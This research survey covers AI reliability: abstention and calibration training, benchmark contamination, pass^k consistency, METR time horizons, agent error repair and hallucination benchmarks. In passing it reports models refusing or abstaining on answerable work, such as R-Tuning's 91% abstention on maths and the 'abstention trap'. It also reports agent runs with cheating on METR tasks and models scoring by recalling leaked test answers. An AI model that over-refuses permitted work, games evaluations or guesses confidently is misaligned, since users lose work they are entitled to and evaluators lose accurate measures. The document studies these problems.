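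With a stated rubric, the check raised every score in the table, but the accuracy columns use a different version of it. When the rubric set no penalty for errors, abstaining was pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 comes from this version. The result is still relevant to developers because a system can switch between the two versions only if it knows the penalty.

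Stating the penalty also helped models that didn't use the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But without the check, all four models were still overconfident when the stated penalty was 3 or 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary benchmarks are closer to real use in one respect, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could respond well to explicit penalties and still misjudge how much an error matters when a question states no penalty. Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not prevent errors. OpenAI gave an open-source model this instruction when asking for Adam Kalai's birthday, and the model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

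### Training models to abstain

The open-rubric experiment changed the questions without retraining the models. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead changed the training reward. It trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. A two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. A three-way reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The three-way reward is the same as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

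The training method samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the two-way reward, both earn −1, so training favours neither. Under the three-way reward, the abstention earns more than the average and becomes more probable. If the model gives one right answer and one abstention, the abstention earns less than the average and becomes less probable. The three-way reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it can't answer and to attempt those it can.

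These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents to consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-way reward produced half as many wrong answers as the two-way reward, but also about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Without documents, training with the two-way reward raised the error rate from 44.5% to 57.2%. Training with the three-way reward lowered it to 16.3%, but the model then abstained on 45% of the questions.

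Many of those abstentions were well placed. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%, while the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong on nearly all the questions.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second column below gives the threshold each reward implies.

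| Reward for abstaining | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 led the model to withhold about 4 more wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 6 more right ones. The share of attempted answers that were wrong fell only from 26% to 24%. To lower it further without withholding so many right answers, the model would need to identify more accurately which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

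A three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain on every question, which *KARL* (2026) calls an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the best reward in those groups. The model may come to abstain on everything before it has learned which questions it can answer. Every response in a group then earns the same reward, so learning stops because there is no better response to reinforce. *KARL* avoids this by training the model to find right answers first and adjusting its abstentions later.

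*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes another safeguard, this one for models that search for information. The model gets a higher reward for abstaining on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly, and that reward falls if it abstains more often than expected.

These methods do not specify how large the penalty should be. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty gives a model a single trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions it answers. If errors matter more or less to a developer's users than that penalty assumes, the developer generally has to retrain the model or choose another one. *TIAR* (2026) mentions an alternative in which the user states a risk score t between 0 and 1, and an abstention earns 2t − 1. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the model should answer only when its chance of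 being right is above t. This applies the idea of an open rubric to training, but it depends on users stating what they want.

### Training models to state their confidence

A model can instead answer every question and give its confidence in each answer, so that users can decide which answers to trust. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to do this with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong answer earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

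If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. That leaves p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to state accurately.

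Damani and colleagues show that some other ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, a model that gives an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and correctly states 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average. It would earn more, a score of 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from more than one passage. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both relevant passages from two thirds of the examples. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers.

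| Training | Right, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Right, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the six datasets not used in training, its calibration error was 21 percentage points. This is still large, but it is less than half the error after ordinary reinforcement learning, which had made the base model's calibration worse. Damani and colleagues say that calibration on unfamiliar material is often poor in absolute terms, and that their model may still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

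RLCR also does not withhold any answers. Almost 38% of the model's HotpotQA answers were still wrong, and the benefit depends on someone using the stated confidence. An application could hide answers whose stated confidence falls below a chosen threshold, without retraining the model. Otherwise, users would see the wrong answers along with a number they might ignore. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. *RL-ARC* (2026) later used a reward like RLCR's and also drew on the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

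### Whether gains carry over to new questions

The benefits of the three-way reward carried over to other benchmarks. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on CRAG, but it also made far fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions. With documents to consult, its error rate fell from 50.7% to 24.9% on Natural Questions, from 49.0% to 14.9% on HotpotQA and from 73.0% to 15.9% on MuSiQue. It also answered more questions correctly on all three. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the same kind of training reduced the error rate from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly raised accuracy.

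An older method generalized much worse. R-Tuning trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it failed in repeated attempts. After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got only 2.4% right, down from 83.0%. Its error rate also fell, to 6.4%, so reporting that rate without the abstentions would make the result look like an improvement.

These models are small and date from 2024. Evidence on newer models mostly concerns accuracy. One obstacle to interpreting it is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which can let a model score well by recalling answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls contamination "benchleaking" and distinguishes it from "benchmaxxing", in which developers tailor a model to a benchmark without training on its test questions.

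*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and its official answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in the original.

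The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last, while Hy3-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept nearly all of their scores. The adjusted averages are not estimates of true ability. The adjustment gives no credit for memorized problems that a model might also be able to solve, but the strict matching rule misses leaked questions that a model has memorized only roughly.

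Contamination also affects released models. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing 500 real problems in public software projects, and the solutions are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

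OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that was not in the problem description. The reviewers considered the flawed problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Scores still kept rising. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, which would be 15 failures out of 500. If Vals AI used the same tests, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems. Memory of the original fixes would explain this, although a stronger model might also guess some of the unstated requirements. Either way, a 3% failure rate on this benchmark is weak evidence of how often the model fails on new software problems.

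One way to check for overfitting is to change familiar tasks. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The difference looks larger in failure rates, which rose from 24% to 38% for DeepSeek and doubled from 16% to 32% for Kimi. Some of the alterations may have made the tasks harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.

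Rewording the questions is a weaker check, because a contaminated model can also do well on the reworded versions and appear clean. *CleanScore* (2026) trained four small models on leaked GSM8K questions, then tested them on the original wording and on reworded versions. The training raised accuracy on the original wording by 12.5 to 46 points, and a substantial share of the gain carried over to the reworded versions. Accuracy on unleaked questions fell by nine points, so the gain did not come from a general improvement in arithmetic.

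Developers can also overfit to a test that has no fixed questions, such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors supply the prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that raising the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited.

The same researchers also tested how much a developer could gain by submitting several versions and publishing the best score. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error and reflects chance in the voting. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

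Newly written tasks offer the clearest evidence that gains carry over, at least until the tasks have been public for some time. Epoch AI, a research group, says the original 113 DeepSWE tasks are not copies of fixes in public projects, which limits contamination. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 passed 67% on the June 2026 leaderboard that theanonymousone shared in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (2026). Models that could only recall old solutions would not do so well, so much of the improvement in programming is real, but these models still failed about a third of their attempts.

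When a benchmark's tasks change, some models' scores fall much more than others'. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced the programming tasks of an earlier version with more varied and demanding ones. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 53.3% to 42.8%. SWE-2, which had been close behind them at 50.0%, fell to 23.9%. The new tasks require changes to 67% more files on average, so some decline was likely even without overfitting. SWE-2 may have fitted the old tasks too closely, or it may handle large changes less well, but neither problem was visible in the old scores.

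## Repeated tests on easy questions and long tasks

Models fail new or altered tasks often enough for researchers to count the failures easily, but leading models miss so few questions on older, easier benchmarks that the remaining errors could be faults in the answer key. To measure how often a model fails at easy work, researchers have to check the questions by hand and ask each one several times. Repetition matters even more for agents, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, because one early mistake can spoil every later step.

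### Faults in the questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, studied 15 saturated benchmarks, on which leading models scored too high for the tests to separate them. They gave 3,662 questions to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. For one visual benchmark, they inspected all the questions. They corrected wrong official answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One contradictory problem from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The remaining 3,000 questions form their "platinum benchmarks", on which a perfect score should be possible.

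On eight of the 14 benchmarks they could compare, faulty questions caused at least three quarters of the apparent model errors. The share varied widely, as these four examples show:

| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | Average errors per model, cleaned | Apparent errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 of 300 | 5.2 of 274 | 48% |
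| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 of 250 | 9.9 of 164 | 82% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 10% |

Nearly all of the remaining errors on the Winograd questions were real mistakes by the models, so faulty benchmarks don't explain the remaining errors in general. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

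The scores are out of date, because the models are from January 2025 or earlier. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, made 23 errors on the 3,000 cleaned questions and none on ten of the 15 benchmarks. The patterns in the errors will stay useful for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students among buses with 6 seats each to get exactly 737 buses, and then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models named the first event in more than 85% of cases. A model with a low average error rate can therefore still get a narrow type of question wrong nearly every time.

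Nobody inspected questions on which every model agreed with the official answer, so the cleaning method would have missed any wrong answers among them. The number of faults found is therefore a minimum. However, 100 of the mathematics questions also appeared in another team's re-checked benchmark, and the two teams agreed on 99 of them.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues, at Google, wrote new easy questions and tested much newer models on them. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and 79 of the families include images. Typical tasks are counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or following an instruction about the format of an answer. The 18 models in the main comparison answered each prompt six times without tools, producing 58,752 answers in total.

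If a model answers a prompt correctly on c of n runs, Kelly and colleagues estimate the two measures of repeated success as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first formula subtracts the share of possible draws that contain only failures, and the second counts the draws that contain only successes. For n = 6 and k = 4, they give these values:

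| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pass@k is the appropriate measure when a program can check the answers and keep a correct one, as with a mathematical proof. If the user acts on every answer, pass^k is appropriate instead.

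The family versions combine four prompts:

family pass@k = 1 − (product of 1 − pass@k over the four prompts)

family pass^k = product of pass^k over the four prompts

Family pass^4 is therefore the probability that all 16 attempts, four at each prompt, succeed. It ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% across the models. Family pass@4, which requires only one success in 16, was at least 98.5% for every model, so it hardly distinguishes them.

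| Model | Single attempts (pass@1) | Four of four on a prompt (pass^4) | 16 of 16 in a family (family pass^4) | 16 of 16 if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
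| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the single-attempt rate raised to the 16th power. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.978 to the 16th power is about 70%. The observed 92.4% is much higher, which means that the model's failures cluster on particular prompts instead of occurring at random.

Its other scores imply that GPT-6.2 Astra failed 11 prompts on all six runs, which accounts for 66 of its 73 failed answers. With such strong clustering, asking a failed question again would almost never have helped, but someone whose questions did not resemble those 11 prompts would have seen hardly any errors.

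Failures cluster mostly on single prompts, not on whole families. If GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the four prompts in a family were independent, its family pass^4 would be 0.975 to the fourth power, or about 90%, which is close to the actual 92.4%. Among the 12 highest-ranked models, most families with any failure had just one failing prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six runs. Success on a question is therefore only weak evidence that a model will handle a slightly different version.

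Models from different companies also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A second model asked to check the first would miss some of these errors.

Some models fail less consistently than GPT-6.2 Astra. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

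### Images, reasoning effort and grading

Errors in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects made up 23%. The mix of prompts explains part of the 73%, since 58% of the prompts include an image, but visual errors are still over-represented. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, assigned the causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

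Users can choose how much reasoning text many of the models generate before answering. More reasoning helped a lot with text and symbols but little with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing overall.

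More reasoning made GPT-6.2 Astra consistent on prompts that it could already answer some of the time, but didn't reduce the share that it couldn't answer in four attempts. Its pass^4 rose from 90.7% at low effort to 97.5% at the highest setting, while its pass@4 stayed at 97.9%.

Refusals and answers that ran out of space also counted as failures. They made up about 5% of all failures but affected some models more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and its family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if its refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

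Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference. Claude Fable 5.2 then audited the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them, or roughly 0.3% of all runs, as possibly correct. The audit did not cover answers marked right, so it doesn't measure how many errors the grader missed. Missed errors matter most for the best models, because even a few in every thousand answers would noticeably change a measured error rate of 2.2%.

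### How the choice of prompts affects the rates

Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They applied the same rule to each variant, using a panel of seven earlier models. They also looked for failures that would seem absurd to an ordinary person. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% error rate therefore applies to questions chosen to cause errors. Its error rate on the easy questions people ask every day is probably lower, but this benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

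Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not selected to target these models directly. These models may still share weaknesses with their predecessors. Six of the seven models on the panel came from Google or Anthropic, which may have given OpenAI's newer models an advantage.

People also made mistakes on these questions. Four people, working without tools, attempted each of 315 original prompts, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The team kept only the prompts that at least three of the four had solved. After a further audit, the team removed 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults, so newly written questions need checking for faults too. On the 136 original prompts in the final benchmark, individual human raters scored 90.8%.

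The human score is lower than the single-attempt score of each of the 12 highest-ranked models, although the models also answered the variants. It is somewhat inflated, because only prompts with a human score of at least 75% were selected. Nobody measured whether people could succeed 16 times out of 16. If their mistakes were independent, they would do so for only about 21% of families.

The tasks that were hard for people also differed from those that were hard for models, so human difficulty is a poor guide to where a model will fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models.

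### Agents that repeat the same task

The measure pass^k comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers and changes records such as flight bookings. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the result that GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight. Agents' failures therefore cluster too, in this case on particular tasks.

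A larger test shows the same pattern in 2026 models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of single attempts and completed 46.9% of the tasks all 20 times (pass^20). If every attempt had an independent 58.3% chance of success, only about one task in 50,000 would succeed all 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@20), more than any other model tested, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. A buyer who looked only at pass@20 would choose a less reliable model for unattended work.

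These pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because the benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still contributes 36%. GPT-5.2 has a reported pass^20 of 11.8%, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%. The formula that Kelly and colleagues use would give the lower figure.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency separately from success. For each task, they calculate

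(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every time scores perfectly, so this measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

Researchers ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times per task on tau-bench and on GAIA, a test of web research and file handling. Success rates rose considerably with newer models, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to changes and the accuracy of stated confidence, improved only slightly. Consistency remained low. The models performed well despite simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

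Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Success rates rose on these tasks, and so did the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence, because correct, confident agents were no longer marked wrong due to errors in the answer key. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain why agents' results vary from run to run.

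Many agent benchmarks cannot be used to answer this question. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a successor to tau-bench, tests agents on building customer-service agents. It ran each of its 53 tasks only once per configuration because of the cost.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research nonprofit, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

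Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
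| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

A user who needs 80% reliability can therefore delegate only much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. Extending the fitted curve for Claude Mythos Preview would put its 99% horizon at three to four minutes. That figure isn't a measurement, but it shows how quickly task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

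The horizons have grown since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR has found the 50% and 80% trends very similar, so the 80% horizon has grown at about the same pace, though it is still several times shorter than the 50% horizon.

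All of these numbers are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The treatment of runs with cheating can change the estimate far more. According to Metavert, the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

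METR also says its tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Whether the risk of failure is constant

The simplest account of failure on long tasks is that each step has the same small chance of going wrong and a single error is fatal. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of N steps succeeds with probability p to the power N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that with 99% success per step, the chance of completing the task falls below one half at 69 steps.

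If the risk of failure per minute of human work were constant, a model's 80% horizon on METR's curves would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. In the table above, it is a quarter or less for every model, so success falls more slowly on long tasks than it would under a constant risk. Some analysts, including the philosopher Toby Ord, have concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on.

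*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves can't support that conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are hard, with a 50% risk of failure per hour, and the other half are easy, with a 1% risk. Average success would be 75% for one-hour tasks, 62% for two hours, 51% for four and 46% for eight. The curve flattens even though the risk within each task never changes, because at eight hours the agent fails almost all the hard tasks and nearly every success is on an easy one.

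Repeated runs show that tasks differ in this way. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that, across METR's whole data set, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

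Repeated runs can also test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. Zhao compared the two probabilities in METR's data and found no evidence that risk falls as a task goes on. For nine of the ten leading models in the newer data, the main analysis suggested that risk rises. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten.

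The test also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao checked this with chains of simple calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. An open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model showed a larger drop at longer lengths.

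A developer therefore can't predict success on long tasks by compounding the error rate per step measured on short ones. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Both models are small and the task involved no tools, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

### Errors and repairs

In real tasks, an error need not be fatal, because the agent may notice it and put it right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes this with three probabilities per step: q that a sound run picks up an error, r that the agent repairs it, and b that the error turns into a failure. The chance that an error eventually proves fatal is then

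b / (r + b)

Suppose q is 1% and b is 10%. If the agent never repairs an error, half of its runs fail within about 80 steps. If it has a 30% chance of repairing an error at each step, only a quarter of errors are fatal, and half of its runs fail within about 285 steps. Halving q would roughly double the 285 steps, so a developer can extend reliable runs by preventing errors or by helping the agent repair them.

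*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks and found that in 39% to 44% of them, the agent had made an error and then fixed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often left the first one unrepaired. These findings are compatible because the first covers only successful runs, so it leaves out runs that failed because the agent never fixed its error.

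Errors also make further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in repeated runs of another agent benchmark, an agent's tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual sequence if its previous call had done so. This held when the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same task.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. Zhao's experiment is evidence against the second point, at least for calculations, because the same steps went wrong more often in longer tasks. But the experiment does support the advice to check work along the way. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, the model's error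 rate fell back to about that of a short task.

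## Tests of factual recall, cited answers and search

An agent can correct a failed calculation by redoing it, but reasoning cannot supply an obscure date that a model never learned. Without outside help, a model asked for a fact can only recall it, guess or abstain. Some benchmarks measure how often models do each. Others require long answers with citations, or let the model search the web, which is closer to how lawyers, doctors and researchers work. Hallucination rates on these tests range from about 1% to more than 80%, sometimes for the same model.

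### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the benchmark AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as business, health, law and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program built on a language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or deleted the ambiguous ones. For instance, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had several possible answers until the program specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The team also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard.

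Models answer from memory, without tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question requires the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

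If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four categories, the main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate here is the conditional rate, with partially correct answers counted as not correct. The net scoring is equivalent to deducting one point for each wrong answer. Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, which is the score a program would get by abstaining on every question.

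### High accuracy with a high hallucination rate

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, at 57%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* put its hallucination rate at 86%. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 correctly. It answered 86% of those wrongly, or about 37, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6. Its net score was 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the test's leaderboard.

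The 86% doesn't mean that most of GPT-5.5's answers were false. Of the answers that were either right or wrong, about 39% were wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 55%, but a hallucination rate of 50%. It gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Someone who chose GPT-5.5 for its accuracy would have got 2 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones per 100 hard questions.

A low rate can be just as misleading. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. It seldom guessed wrongly when it lacked the right answer, but the rate doesn't measure how often it had the right answer.

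### More knowledge or more abstention

The lowest hallucination rate at launch was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the questions right. By April 2026 the lowest was 17%, for Grok 4.20. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that this model had a rate of 15%, the lowest among leading models, and got half the questions right.

The rate alone can't show whether models learned more or guessed less. The table below separates these effects for successive models from OpenAI and Google, all tested on the original version of the test. The columns for wrong answers and abstentions are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

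| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
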